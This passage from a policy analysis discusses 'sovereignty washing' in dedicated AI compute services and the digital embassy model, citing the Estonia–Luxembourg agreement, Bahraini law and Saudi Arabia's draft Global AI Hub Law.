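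Critics use the term "sovereignty washing" for products that give a customer more control in one respect but make it more dependent in another. The charge is partly fair here. Global AI offers more control than a shared cloud, which would benefit customers that want to keep their data away from other tenants. But a foreign government that moved from a local data center to Endicott would gain newer GPUs and lose legal control, so calling the service "sovereign" would mislead that customer. "Dedicated" or "isolated" would be a fairer description, and Global AI already uses both ideas in its marketing.

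### Digital embassies

The World Economic Forum has proposed digital embassies to reduce the legal part of the problem. In this arrangement, one country hosts another's data or computing and agrees that the guest's law will govern it. Estonia pioneered the arrangement after large cyberattacks in 2007 showed how much the state depended on its computers. In 2017, it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of essential government records in a secure facility there, under Estonian control and with protections like those of a diplomatic mission. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

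A host country can also do this through its own legislation. Bahraini law lets foreign countries apply their laws to designated cloud facilities, with case-by-case approval. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law offers several versions of this arrangement. The strictest is a "private hub", a dedicated site that operates only under the guest country's law. If the draft passes, a foreign government renting computers in Saudi Arabia could have stronger legal protection than HUMAIN is known to have in the United States.

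In addition to a treaty, the Forum's framework calls for lasting political support, rules about who can see the data, technical safeguards and independent oversight, possibly by a joint commission of the two countries. The Forum says the guest should be allowed to use encryption without sharing the keys, and should be able to move its work elsewhere. It also suggests protection against the host taking capacity back when its own demand rises, which is a realistic worry when GPUs are scarce.

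Even with a digital embassy, the host country still controls the roads, the electricity and the border, and it could seize the machines if it were willing to break the treaty. Estonia's agreement works well partly because Luxembourg is a close ally and the main systems remain in Estonia. A country that kept its only large AI cluster abroad would be taking a much bigger risk. A digital embassy also wouldn't guarantee access to the next generation of chips.

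Global AI's design would suit such an arrangement. Two governments could more easily agree on the legal status of a single-tenant building than of a few servers in a shared hall, and an air gap would make it clearer which machines and data the agreement covered. But Global AI can't grant legal immunity in a customer contract. The US government would have to agree to it, and none of the Forum's examples is in the United States.
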